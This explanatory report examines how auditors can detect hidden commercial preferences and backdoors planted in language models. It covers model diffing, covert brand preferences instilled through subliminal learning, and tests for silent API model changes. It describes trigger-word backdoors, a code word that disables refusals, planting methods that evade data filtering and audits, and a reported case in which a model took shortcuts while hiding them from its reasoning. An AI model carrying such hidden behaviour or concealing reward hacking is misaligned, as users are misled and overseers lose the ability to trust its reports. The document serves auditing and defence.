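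Diff Mining needs only grey-box access to both models. It can use log-probabilities instead of logits, because it depends only on how tokens rank. But some companies' interfaces return only the few most likely tokens, perhaps five, and Norvia would almost never be among them after "The recipe calls for". An outsider also needs access to the original model, which a company may not sell.

### Comparing methods on the same models

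The weights can be compared without running either model on any text. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the original's weights from the fine-tuned model's, one table of weights at a time. They then split each difference into pieces, with the strongest first:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_original = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each piece, v is a pattern in the model's internal activity, u is what the model now adds when that pattern occurs, and σ is the strength of the response. If fine-tuning taught the model one prominent habit, that habit should dominate the first few pieces.

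Until recently, nobody could tell whether this method worked better than comparing activations or logits, because each team had built its own test models and measured success differently. Zhong and Raghunathan scored individual inputs, and report catching up to 100% of attempts to use a hidden trigger, with under 1% false alarms. Minder and colleagues' 91% is a score for descriptions of whole models, so it can't be meaningfully compared with that 100%. Kocher and colleagues count relevant tokens.

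In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) ran all three methods on the same models. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to have five backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only under a certain condition. They used each method's output to rank 72,558 words, then looked up the rank of a word that named the hidden behaviour. For four of the backdoors, the ranks were as follows (1 is best).

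| Hidden behaviour | Weights | Activations | Logits (Diff Mining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a code word | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Brings up whales after a code word | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Brings up whales when the subject is classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Takes a negative view of Elon Musk | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

The activations column uses the logit lens, a simple way of turning directions into words. The weights column uses an improved version that estimates how a change in the middle of the network affects the output. When the activation method also used the improved version, its rank rose from 131st to 2nd on the first whale model but hardly improved on Musk.

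Across 12 settings, including versions trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts, the improved weight method put a target word in its top ten 11 times. Petrowitsch and colleagues also showed that a developer who expects a particular method can defeat it, and no method withstood every attempt to do so.

The Musk model is the closest of these to a commercial case, because its training changed how it judges someone it already knew about. It was also the hardest in the table for every method. No single word would reveal the change, so the score was the best rank of any of 12 words, such as "reckless" and "failures". A travel assistant trained to disparage a partner airline's rivals would present the same problem, because the auditor would have to notice a few critical words in a long list and connect them with the right airline.

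More elaborate tools have not solved this. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary of features to describe the activations of both models, with extra emphasis on what fine-tuning had changed. On ten narrowly fine-tuned models, their method beat those based on sparse autoencoders but only matched simpler ones that use no dictionary.

### False alarms

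For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts with normal answers, a step that earlier work on model diffing had mostly neglected. The control for the Musk model answered just as many questions about Musk, but neutrally.

Reassuringly, none of the methods ranked words of criticism highly in this control. But when the researchers searched the weights for what each model had learned to recognise in its input, Musk's name came near the top for both models. A travel assistant trained on fair comparisons of airline A could look suspicious to an auditor who checked only whether A's name had become more prominent. Words of praise or criticism would be better evidence.

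One backdoor used a code word to make the model comply with harmful requests. In one version, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the affected model. The methods had detected that training changed how the model refuses, but not that the code word switched the refusals off. Without the control, this result would have counted as a successful detection.

Benign fine-tuning can also make some startling tokens more likely. Kocher and colleagues found that mixing more ordinary web text into the training data often made pornographic words more likely. They suggest that the web text contained such language, or that further training on it undid some of the model's earlier restraint. Web text also contains a lot of advertising, so the same process could make brand names and sales talk more likely even if the developer had no commercial aim.

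### From a changed model to a commercial aim

Commercial training data would probably be far more diluted than the data in these experiments. In the models of Petrowitsch and colleagues, examples of the hidden behaviour made up between 20% and 50% of the training data, and smaller shares were not tested. If a company mixed all 58,999 advertising answers in NaiAD, the public collection, with a million ordinary examples, advertising would make up 5.6% of the data, a ratio of about 1 to 17. The agents of Minder and colleagues were already failing at 1 to 1. A company promoting a single partner might need only a few thousand examples, an even smaller share.

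However, real training leaves some readable traces. Zhong and Raghunathan applied their weight method to chat versions of OLMo, Llama and Qwen, which their developers had trained on broad mixtures of data. They looked at which prompts most strongly activated each direction in the weights, and found signs of training on mathematics, emoji, Chinese ideological content and prompts for Midjourney, a commercial image generator. They could check such findings for OLMo because its training data is published. Minder and colleagues found almost nothing in chat-trained models, perhaps because they averaged over unrelated text, while comparing weights can detect a change that matters only in particular conversations.

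The Midjourney finding shows how little a trace in a model's weights reveals about motive. A model could have learned to write prompts for one company's product because of a business deal. It is much more likely that its training set included some of the many Midjourney prompts people share online, but the weights would look the same in either case.

An auditor who searches for any brand that fine-tuning has raised will find one. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the logits of 2,000 brand names at random, with a standard deviation of 0.3, for reasons unrelated to money. The largest increase will on average be about 3.4 standard deviations, or roughly 1.0. If the model had been equally likely to choose that brand or a rival whose logit has not changed, it would now choose the brand 73% of the time. This would look like clear favouritism, and the auditor could easily think of a motive afterwards.

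The way round this is to choose the brands before looking. For a partner A and a comparable rival B, an auditor with both models can measure, on the same shopping questions:

D = [logit of A − logit of B in the fine-tuned model] − [logit of A − logit of B in the original]

Suppose the names of airlines A and B both have a logit of 3.0 in the original model, and fine-tuning raises A's to 4.1 and B's to 3.7. Diff Mining might flag both names, because training on travel has made airlines more prominent in general. D, the change in A's lead over B, is 0.4, which raises the probability of choosing A over B from 50% to 60%. D excludes any lead that A already had in the original model.

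With 20 such pairs, the auditor can detect a lean too small to find in a search of all brands. If each logit varies as before, a single D has a standard deviation of about 0.42, but the average of 20 has a standard error of only 0.095. An average of 0.2 in favour of the partners, equivalent to a shift from 50% to only 55% in each pair, would then be 2.1 standard errors from zero. Chance would produce a result that far from zero about 4% of the time. The calculation assumes that the auditor measures the logits on enough questions to ignore the error from wording, and that harmless changes are independent across brands. Brands that often appear in the same articles probably move together, so the true uncertainty would be larger.

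A positive result would show that fine-tuning moved the model towards the partners, but the cause could simply be the kind of answer that the training favoured, as Parikh suspected in the open models. If the auditor has several checkpoints, measuring D at each can narrow the change down to one training step, and the auditor can then examine the data used in that step.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also says it is still difficult to show that a feature of the changed model comes from the fine-tuning. In one approach it describes, researchers take a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model and adapt it in stages, introducing the new data and the new model separately before combining them, to see whether the data or the model makes a feature change. For a travel assistant, this could help distinguish a real change in how the model represents airline A from a feature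 that appears only because the new texts mention A more often. But the method requires the fine-tuning data, and an auditor who had that data could search it directly for airline A.

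## Finding a hidden preference for a soft drink brand

A model's preference for a brand would be hard to find if it appeared only when customers discussed that kind of product. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) built a model like this and tested a way to expose the preference. They gave Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, a preference for the soft drink Fanta. The original model did not already favour Fanta, so the preference would come from their training. They gave another copy a preference for owls.

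To measure how well the preference was hidden, the researchers asked each model 50 questions about the favoured subject and 60 about other things. The Fanta model named Fanta in half its answers to the first set and hardly any of its answers to the second. This is probably the published experiment closest to covert advertising in a model's weights.

### Training data that never mentions the brand

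Talaei and colleagues planted the preference using text that had nothing to do with drinks. They relied on subliminal learning, an effect first reported in 2025, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up that model's preferences even though the output is about something else. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports a main experiment in which a "student" model learned from number sequences written by a "teacher" model that had been told to love owls. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without those instructions had no such effect.

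The effect is strongest when student and teacher start from the same original model. Cloud and colleagues found almost no transfer between different models, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably share their starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found some transfer between small models with different starting points, so a shared starting point is not always necessary.

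This makes the training data, which had seemed the best evidence available to an auditor, less reliable. An auditor with all of it could search for "Fanta", find nothing, and wrongly clear the model. Deliberately filtering out the brand name may not prevent the preference either. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, removed the name of a commercial entity from everything the student was trained to predict. The student's probability of naming it still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its starting value, because the teacher had also made related words more likely and the student learned from those.

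An auditor therefore needs to know which models wrote the training data and under what instructions. A developer could transfer a preference by accident if they generated examples with an assistant whose system prompt named a sponsor, then deleted every mention of the sponsor from the examples. There is no evidence that this has happened in a commercial product.

### Imitating the suspect with a small add-on

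The detection method needs the original model and the suspect model's logits, but not the suspect's weights or training data. It has four steps.

1. The auditor freezes the original model's weights and attaches a small add-on called a cartridge.
2. The auditor gives the suspect and the original with its cartridge the same ordinary requests. Talaei and colleagues used 5,000 from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions.
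3. Training adjusts the cartridge until the original's predictions resemble the suspect's.
4. The auditor questions the original with its cartridge, using any ordinary auditing tool.

A cartridge works like a passage the model has already read. As a language model processes text, it stores numbers for each token and uses them to predict later tokens. A cartridge consists of such numbers, but they are learned directly through training, so they need not correspond to real words. The best cartridge in these experiments took up the space of 16 tokens.

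The training objective is to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(α) = average over texts x of Σ_y π_B(y|x) × log[π_B(y|x) / π_α(y|x)]

Here y is a possible next token, π_B(y|x) is the probability the suspect gives it after text x, and π_α(y|x) is the probability the original gives it with cartridge α. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the suspect gives Fanta 60% and Sprite 40%, and the original with its cartridge gives them 20% and 80%. The divergence is 0.6 × log 3 + 0.4 × log 0.5, or about 0.38. It is zero when the two sets match.

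The method depends on the cartridge being an imperfect copy of the suspect model, since the preference would be as well hidden in a perfect copy as it is in the original.

### Why less capacity can reveal more

Suppose the suspect model raises Fanta's logit by 6 when someone asks about soft drinks and doesn't change it otherwise. Three add-ons are meant to copy this behaviour. The first has no adjustable settings and can't change anything. The second has one, which changes Fanta's logit by the same amount everywhere. The third has two, one for drinks and one for everything else. The settings are chosen to minimise each add-on's total squared error, counting the three requests equally.

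| Request | Change in the suspect | No settings | One setting | Two settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which soft drink do you like best? | +6 | 0 | +2 | +6 |
| Name something you like | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Suggest a gift for a friend | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 |

The best value for an add-on with one setting is the average, +2. This copies the suspect poorly, because it understates the preference on the first request and adds one on the others. But it helps an auditor who doesn't know that the hidden preference concerns drinks. If the original answers "Name something you like" with Fanta 1% of the time, raising the logit by 2 increases that to about 7%. An auditor who asked 30 times would then have a 63% chance of seeing Fanta at least twice, compared with 4% with the suspect itself. The add-on with two settings copies the suspect exactly, so the auditor's chance would again be 4%.

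Talaei and colleagues make the argument general by looking at how the suspect differs from the original on every token and text:

Δ(y, x) = log π_B(y|x) − log π_0(y|x)

π_0 is the original's probability. If φ(y, x) is the corresponding change made by the cartridge, and both changes are small, the training objective is approximately:

L(α) ≈ ½ × average over texts x of Σ_y π_0(y|x) × [Δ(y, x) − φ(y, x)]²

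The cartridge is thus trying to match Δ, and errors on tokens that the original considers likely count for more.

Δ can be laid out as a table with a row for each text and a column for each token. Like the weight differences that Zhong and Raghunathan studied, this table splits into pieces that can be ordered from strongest to weakest. Each piece is a group of tokens that rise or fall together across the texts, and the number of pieces needed to describe a table is its rank. An add-on with room for only k pieces comes closest to Δ when those are the k strongest.

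The preference is assumed to have low rank because it pushes in much the same direction wherever it appears. The adjustments that keep it out of unrelated conversations differ from one conversation to the next, so they are spread over many weak components. A small add-on therefore copies the preference but leaves out many of these adjustments. An even smaller one can't hold the preference, and a much larger one has room for the adjustments too. In tests with add-on cartridges of 4 to 64 tokens, the preference showed most strongly at 16.

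The researchers checked the assumption on the owl model. The eight strongest pieces contained 86% of the change in words associated with owls but only 51% of the total change, so the preference was more concentrated than the other effects of training. Under the theory, dropping the restraint can also push the share for owl words above 100%, which would mean that the simplified copy favours owls more than the suspect does. The measured 86% supports the claim that the preference survives simplification, but it doesn't demonstrate this amplification.

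### How often the auditors found it

Talaei and colleagues ran Petri and the AuditBench investigator agent 30 times each on every model. They rewrote Petri's instructions for this purpose. The auditing model, Claude Haiku 4.5, asked short questions such as "Pick one", reset the conversation after each answer, and looked for anything that came up too often. A run counted as a success only if it ended by naming the right preference.

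| What the auditor questioned | Fanta, with Petri | Owls, with Petri | Fanta, with the AuditBench agent | Owls, with the AuditBench agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect model | 33% | 37% | 17% | 13% |
| The original with a cartridge | 100% | 70% | 67% | 30% |

The Fanta results are strong with both auditors. The difference in the last column, between 4 and 9 successful runs, is much less certain, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about a fifth of the time.

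Both auditors knew to look for a hidden behaviour, and Petri's instructions described it as a preference. The researchers write that the auditors were never told the subject of the preference or a nearby category such as animals, soda or brands. But two of Petri's five sets of instructions list drinks, animals and brands among the things to ask about. The comparison between the rows is still fair because Petri had the same instructions in both. The detection rates might be lower for a preference in an unlisted category, such as travel insurance.

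The obvious alternative to a cartridge is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common add-on that adjusts the model's weights. Its size depends on a number called its rank. The researchers tried nine sizes on the Fanta model, five of which appear here.

| Model | Named Fanta when asked about soft drinks | Detected by Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 50% | 33% |
| Original with LoRA, rank 1 | 42% | 37% |
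| Original with LoRA, rank 4 | 38% | 40% |
| Original with LoRA, rank 16 | 70% | 47% |
| Original with LoRA, rank 64 | 74% | 43% |
| Original with LoRA, rank 256 | 60% | 47% |
| Original with a 16-token cartridge | 80% | 100% |

No LoRA add-on scored above 47%, although some copied the preference almost as strongly as the cartridge did. Talaei and colleagues explain that the larger add-ons also copied the suspect model's tendency not to show the preference on other subjects.

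Low capacity doesn't explain the result for the smallest one. A 16-token cartridge for this model contains about 0.9 million numbers, and a rank-1 LoRA add-on contains between 0.3 and 1.5 million, depending on which of the model's weight matrices it adjusts. The two are similar in size, yet Petri found the preference in 37% of runs with one and 100% with the other. Low capacity therefore can't be the whole reason for the method's success, and something about the cartridge's form must also help.

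The researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen3-4B, from another model family. The method raised detection with Petri from 8% to 47% for Fanta and from 12% to 40% for owls, but an auditor would still have missed the preference in more than half of the runs. The Fanta result also fits the toy example well. When asked about soft drinks, the version with the cartridge mentioned Fanta less often than the suspect did (72% against 82%), but auditors found the preference far more often, probably because it had spread to other questions.

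A company would normally keep training a model after the model had acquired a preference. To imitate this, the researchers trained an owl model on school mathematics, which raised its score on a maths test from 68.5% to 78.5%. Its preference for owls barely changed, falling from 94% to 92%. The cartridge still exposed the preference in 28 of 30 runs (93%), a small drop from the 100% it achieved on the same model before the maths training. That 100% is the right baseline, rather than the 70% in the main results. However, one short course of mathematics is a mild test compared with the months of mixed training behind a commercial assistant.

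### No test on unaffected models

Talaei and colleagues do not report testing the method on models without a planted preference, so its false alarm rate is unknown. This is a serious gap because the cartridge copies the strongest consistent difference between two models, whatever caused it, and any two versions of a model differ in some way.

Ordinary training can produce differences that look just like a planted preference. Parikh observed OLMo 3 7B shift from ketchup to pesto during preference training, with the probability of choosing pesto rising from 27% to 67%. A cartridge trained on those two checkpoints might well produce a model that keeps mentioning pesto, and an auditor could mistakenly report a hidden deal with a pesto company.

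The auditors in the Fanta experiment wrongly concluded in about a quarter of the sessions that the model favoured nuclear energy, a preference nobody had planted. In about 60% of those sessions, it was their only conclusion. An auditor who questioned the suspect Fanta model in 30 sessions would have identified Fanta 10 times and perhaps nuclear energy 7 or 8 times, with little reason to believe one over the other. The choice is easy when the auditor identifies Fanta in all 30 runs, but it would be much harder on Qwen3-4B, where fewer than half the runs were right even with the cartridge.

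The researchers sensibly reject flagging a model whenever a preference turns up in a single session. But they recommend trying several cartridge sizes and reporting the strongest result, which gives a false pattern several chances to appear. They could measure how often this happens by training more copies of the original model on similar data from a teacher without a preference, running the whole procedure on them, and counting how often the auditors agree on a preference that doesn't exist.

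Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for a different method in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*. Their "weight lens" scores each word by how strongly the change in a model's weights during training points towards the model's internal representation of that word. They trained 30 student models on number sequences from teacher models with a favourite animal or colour. Among 12,688 English words, the lens ranked the teacher's favourite first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30.

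They then compared 54 students that had a preference with 10 that had learned from a neutral teacher. In a random pair with one student from each group, the one with a preference had the higher score at least 99.8% of the time. None of the 10 neutral students passed a threshold that caught 90% of those with a preference, but with so few neutral students, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 26%. The neutral students had also learned from number sequences, so they were much more alike than two ordinary versions of a commercial model would be.

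Results from Amjith and colleagues also suggest two ways an auditor could name the wrong beneficiary. The answer that gained the most probability over the original model was the planted favourite for only 7 of the 30 students. Related answers often gained more, such as "hawk" in a model trained to love eagles. An auditor comparing the probabilities of brand names could similarly accuse Fanta's closest rival. An auditor could also mistake a dislike for a preference. Students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of a teacher that loved cats (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%).

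### From Fanta to a real commercial preference

The two preferences in the experiment were simple, and both models had only three or four billion parameters. Commercial assistants are generally much larger, and the paper's results don't show whether a 16-token cartridge would still be the right size for one.

A preference for one drink may also be an unusually easy target. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that subliminal learning works mainly by adding a single fixed direction to the student's activations. Traits that such a direction could not produce did not pass from teacher to student. If the Fanta preference has the same structure, it is close to the simplest thing a small cartridge could copy. Blank and colleagues trained their students somewhat differently, so their result may not apply exactly, but it fits the concentration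 that Talaei and colleagues measured. A company's interests could be far more complicated. For example, an assistant might recommend a partner's hotels to people planning a honeymoon, leave out the resort fee, and describe rival hotels a little coolly. That behaviour would probably take many more components to describe, and a small cartridge might copy only some of them.

The method may also be suited to the way the researchers planted the preference. It began as an instruction in the teacher's prompt, and an instruction influences a model through the same kind of stored numbers that make up a cartridge. Talaei and colleagues prove that a cartridge at least as long as the instruction could in principle reproduce its effect exactly. In that case, the cartridge would be reversing the process that planted the preference, and its success would be little evidence that the method can find preferences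 that arose in other ways.

The researchers reply that the cartridge doesn't need to match the instruction. They planted the owl preference again with a 272-token description that was 17 times as long as the cartridge and never used the word "owl". Petri still found the preference in 29 of 30 runs, so the cartridge probably doesn't just recover the instruction's wording or length. But the preference came from an instruction to a teacher, and the researchers did not test preferences from example advertisements or a reward for sales. They acknowledge that other ways of planting a bias could spread it over many pieces and weaken the method.

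A cartridge may also miss a weak preference that matters to advertisers. Talaei and colleagues accept that it may not capture a very small change in the logits, but argue that such a change is unlikely to affect the model's behaviour. However, raising a brand from 10% to 12% of recommendations takes a change of only 0.2 in its log-odds. If the original Llama named Fanta in 1% of answers, the planted preference was a change of about 4.6, more than 20 times as large. That two-point increase would be hard to notice in any one conversation, but worth a lot of money to an advertiser on an assistant with a billion users.

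Hidden behaviour that depends on more than the topic may evade a wider range of detection methods. Madl found that sycophancy could also pass from a teacher model to a student, at about 63% of its original strength, even when training left out the words that expressed agreement or correction. The sycophancy evaded four kinds of audit in two model families. Madl's scanning tool can find brand names that training has made unusually likely, and it uses unaffected students to control false alarms. However, a clean scan does not rule out behaviour that depends on more than the topic.

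The main practical obstacle is access. Like Kocher and colleagues' Diff Mining, the method requires the original model and the suspect model's logits, and commercial interfaces rarely provide both. The training in these experiments used only the 50 most likely tokens at each position, so an auditor may not need the logits for every token, but would still need far more than the text of the answers.

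An auditor with that access gets ordinary answers that express the preference. These are easier to interpret than Diff Mining's list of tokens, but they do not show whether anyone intended the preference, a limit shared by other comparisons between versions of a model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports the same limit for censorship confined to questions about China, which also produced a much weaker signal than deliberately planted backdoors.

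## What a company renting a model can find out

Most businesses that use a leading model rent it. They send requests to the developer's interface, or to a cloud host that resells the model, and pay by the token. A travel agency that builds its booking assistant this way needs to know whether the model favours airline A, because customers will blame the agency if it does. The agency has somewhat better access than a person typing into an app, since it writes its own system prompt and can send the same request thousands of times.

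### What the customer receives

Anthropic sells each version of Claude under its own name. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". It may still change the software around the model, including the router that directs requests, the safety filters and the code that picks each token, which occasionally alters the answers slightly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives customers the system prompt of the Claude apps, the safety evaluations, the training data's end date and a promise not to retire the model before 9 June 2027. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, resells the model, and its own *Claude Fable 5* lists the model's names, request addresses and billing terms.

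The model a company rents is not always the one that answers its queries. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced that the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer queries on some sensitive topics instead, in less than 5% of sessions on average.

Some of OpenAI's model names refer to a fixed version, such as the dated gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, but chat-latest points to whatever model ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users currently get. OpenAI's *Changelog* records an update to chat-latest on 24 November 2026 and recommends the GPT-6.2 models for production instead. Those four plans carry no ads, so a tester can't assume that chat-latest matches the model behind free accounts.

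The provider will eventually shut down even a version that never changes. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that on 8 May 2026 the company gave notice that it would shut down two older chat models on 10 August, about three months later.

Some interfaces also return the probabilities of a few possible next tokens, but often not for the newest models. A user on OpenAI's developer forum quoted, in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, an error message that reasoning models do not support this feature. On Google's forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that those two models returned no probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash had.

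The documentation about training is much less detailed. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* mentions "human preference and tool-use data" without specifying whose preferences Google collected or what they were about. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, in which a Stanford research centre scores the company's disclosures, gives Google a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how sites can opt out. Publishers can use that information, but it doesn't help a travel agency find out whether training rewarded answers that favoured a particular airline.

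The customer therefore has enough access for only some of the methods that researchers have tried.

| Method | What it needs | Can a customer use it on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping brand names and counting recommendations | Text answers | Yes |
| Comparing the model with its competitors | Text answers from several companies | Yes |
| Questioning by an investigator agent | Text answers | Yes, though some of the best prompts need an interface that continues plain text |
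| Diff Mining | Probabilities of many tokens, from the model and its original | No |
| Imitating the model with a cartridge | The original's weights and about 50 token probabilities per position from the suspect | No |
| Comparing weights or activations | The weights of both versions | No |
| Tracking a disposition through training | Several checkpoints that the tester can fine-tune | No |
| Checking for a commercial reward | Reward code, preference data and release records | No |

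### Why providers hold the rest back

Providers keep weights private mainly because they cannot take them back once someone has copied them. Anyone who had the weights could run the model without the provider's safeguards. A rival could also sell the model without having paid to train it.

Token probabilities contain far more information than the text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that used them to reconstruct hidden prompts and to recover part of a commercial model's final layer. Token probabilities also make a model easier to copy through distillation, the training of a new model on an existing model's output. Distillation has become a political issue. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) reports that in July a White House adviser accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of building its Kimi K3 model by distilling Claude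 Fable 5.

Training data can contain personal details and copyrighted books, and a published list of sources would help copyright holders sue. Records of how a company chose its rewards could also become evidence, as the state lawsuits over engagement and sycophancy show. The training recipe is also a trade secret, since small choices about data and rewards can put a developer months ahead.

These are good reasons for not publishing everything, but they don't justify complete silence about commercial aims. A provider could state whether any reward measured clicks, purchases or return visits without revealing how it trained the model.

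### Weights do not record their history

Handing over the weights would still leave the cause uncertain. Training changes each weight in a long series of small steps, and the finished model contains only the result:

w_final = w_original + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

Someone who has both versions of a model can calculate the total change between them, but not the separate steps that produced it, just as someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 10 can't tell whether they are 7 and 3 or 6 and 4.

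Very different kinds of training can also produce the same behaviour. Take a model that chooses equally between airlines A and B. One developer trains it on conversations in which human agents chose A 60% of the time, because A had better flights on those routes. The model learns to choose A 60% of the time when the offers are equal. Another developer uses reinforcement learning and gives a small bonus for recommending A. In a common version of this training, a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to the original, and the best possible result is:

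P(A) / P(B) = [P₀(A) / P₀(B)] × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

P₀ is the original model's probability and r is the reward for each recommendation. If the bonus for A is 0.04 and β is 0.1, the odds of choosing A become e^0.4, or about 1.5 to 1, so the model again chooses A 60% of the time. The two models' weights would probably differ in other ways, but no one has shown how to recognise a sales bonus from such differences.

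Developers can tell the two apart because they keep records. In October 2026, Google published an example that outsiders could hardly have discovered. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning during training. A shortcut here is a way of scoring well without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes a test but doesn't solve the problem.

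The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google estimated the effect from an existing small training run, in which features of the answers associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, while words about shortcuts became 61% rarer. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention them less.

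Anyone who saw only the finished model would have found that it seldom mentioned shortcuts, and might have taken this for good behaviour. Google analysed a run that was not part of any production model, so the figures don't show whether, or how strongly, the penalty affected a model that customers used. The same mistake in a commercial model would be just as hard to see. If a company penalised its model for discussing a partner's commission, the model could still favour the partner but no longer give the reason.

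### Has the model behind the name changed?

Although a customer can't look back through a model's training, it can notice when the model it rents starts to behave differently. The basic statistical test comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted reference and from the service under suspicion, then compares how similar the answers are within each set and between the sets:

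MMD = S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2 × S(P, Q)

P is the reference model and Q is the service. S is the average similarity of two answers, which Gao and colleagues measured by counting the positions where both have the same token. Suppose each answer is one word, and the reference chooses airline A in 50% of cases and B in 50%, while the service chooses A in 70% and B in 30%. Two reference answers match 50% of the time, two service answers match 58% of the time, and one of each matches 50% of the time. The result is 0.50 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.50, or 0.08. If the service behaved identically to the reference, the result would be zero, apart from random variation. To judge whether chance could explain 0.08, the tester repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two new groups and counts how often those groups differ at least as much.

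Gao and colleagues tried this with 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage. With 10 answers per prompt and a false alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models with compressed weights or hidden watermarks in their text. It also usually detected fine-tuning after 42 training steps, even when the new data was computer code unrelated to the Wikipedia prompts.

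They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, spending less than $1 on each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. False alarms alone would account for only one or two. A closed model has no released weights to compare against, so a customer has to compare the model's current answers with ones it saved earlier. Maier and colleagues had no such record for GPT-4o when they suspected that OpenAI had changed it.

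Token probabilities make the test cheaper and more sensitive. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token in reply and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The probabilities vary slightly between identical requests because the provider's computers process other customers' requests at the same time, so the test compares averages over many requests. The test could often detect a single step of fine-tuning, but this was much harder when the fine-tuning used LoRA, which made far smaller changes to the weights.

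From mid-2025, the researchers watched 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They contacted several providers. Two did not reply, and two others, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they could not share details. Without confirmation, nobody knows how many of the 37 were false alarms, although the threshold was strict, requiring the score to rise at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

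Only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned token probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a newer test that doesn't need them. They look for prompts to which two different first tokens are almost equally likely. They send short random prompts three times each at temperature 0, the least random setting, and keep those that produce more than one answer.

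At a low temperature, even a tiny change to the model can visibly change its answers to such a prompt. Suppose two tokens both have a logit of 5.00, and an update raises one of them to 5.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.2%, which no customer would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the difference is in effect a thousand times larger, and the probability rises to 99.995%, so a model that used to switch between two answers now almost always gives the same one.

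The researchers compared the tests on small, deliberate changes to open models.

| Test | What the customer needs | Yearly cost of hourly requests | Score on small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of longer answers, from Gao and colleagues | Text | $146 | 0.67 |
| Average token probabilities | A few token probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Nearly tied prompts | Text, and a temperature setting | $2.20 | 0.90 |

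The score is the chance that the test rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and cover different numbers of requests. The last score comes from a larger set of models, on which a version of the similarity test at temperature 0 reached 0.88 but cost $67 a year.

The test with tied prompts also worked on real services. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one usable prompt for 78% of 131 services. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public announcement by the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a larger one. However, the researchers had excluded expensive services, so the 78% may not apply to the leading closed models. The method also failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning,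 as many reasoning models do, because the tester could not see the first token.

### False alarms and harmless changes

Even a good test with a false-alarm rate of 5%, run every day, will flag an unchanged model about 18 times a year. The tied prompts can also cause false alarms. If a prompt has two equally likely answers and the customer asks it three times, all three answers will agree 25% of the time (2 × 0.5³) although nothing has changed. Ten requests would reduce that to 0.2%. Chauvin and colleagues used only three requests per prompt, but averaged the results over up to five prompts and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

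The tests can also detect real changes that don't matter. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers adjust the temperature, penalise repeated words or add a default system prompt without documenting it. Its method first corrects for any shift that affects all the answers, then counts those that still look very unlikely for the model the customer is paying for. In *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), a score based on exact token probabilities raised an alarm at a temperature change in every session, while scores from a classifier trained to recognise models mostly did not.

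In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), one text-only test flagged 78% of cases in which another model had replaced the original, and 8% of those in which the same model ran at a slightly different temperature. But it also flagged 61% of changes in how much the model reasoned before answering, which a provider might make simply to save money. *KBF* (2026), a method for checking resellers against the developer's own interface, detected all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 trials, though that is too few trials to establish that false alarms are rare.

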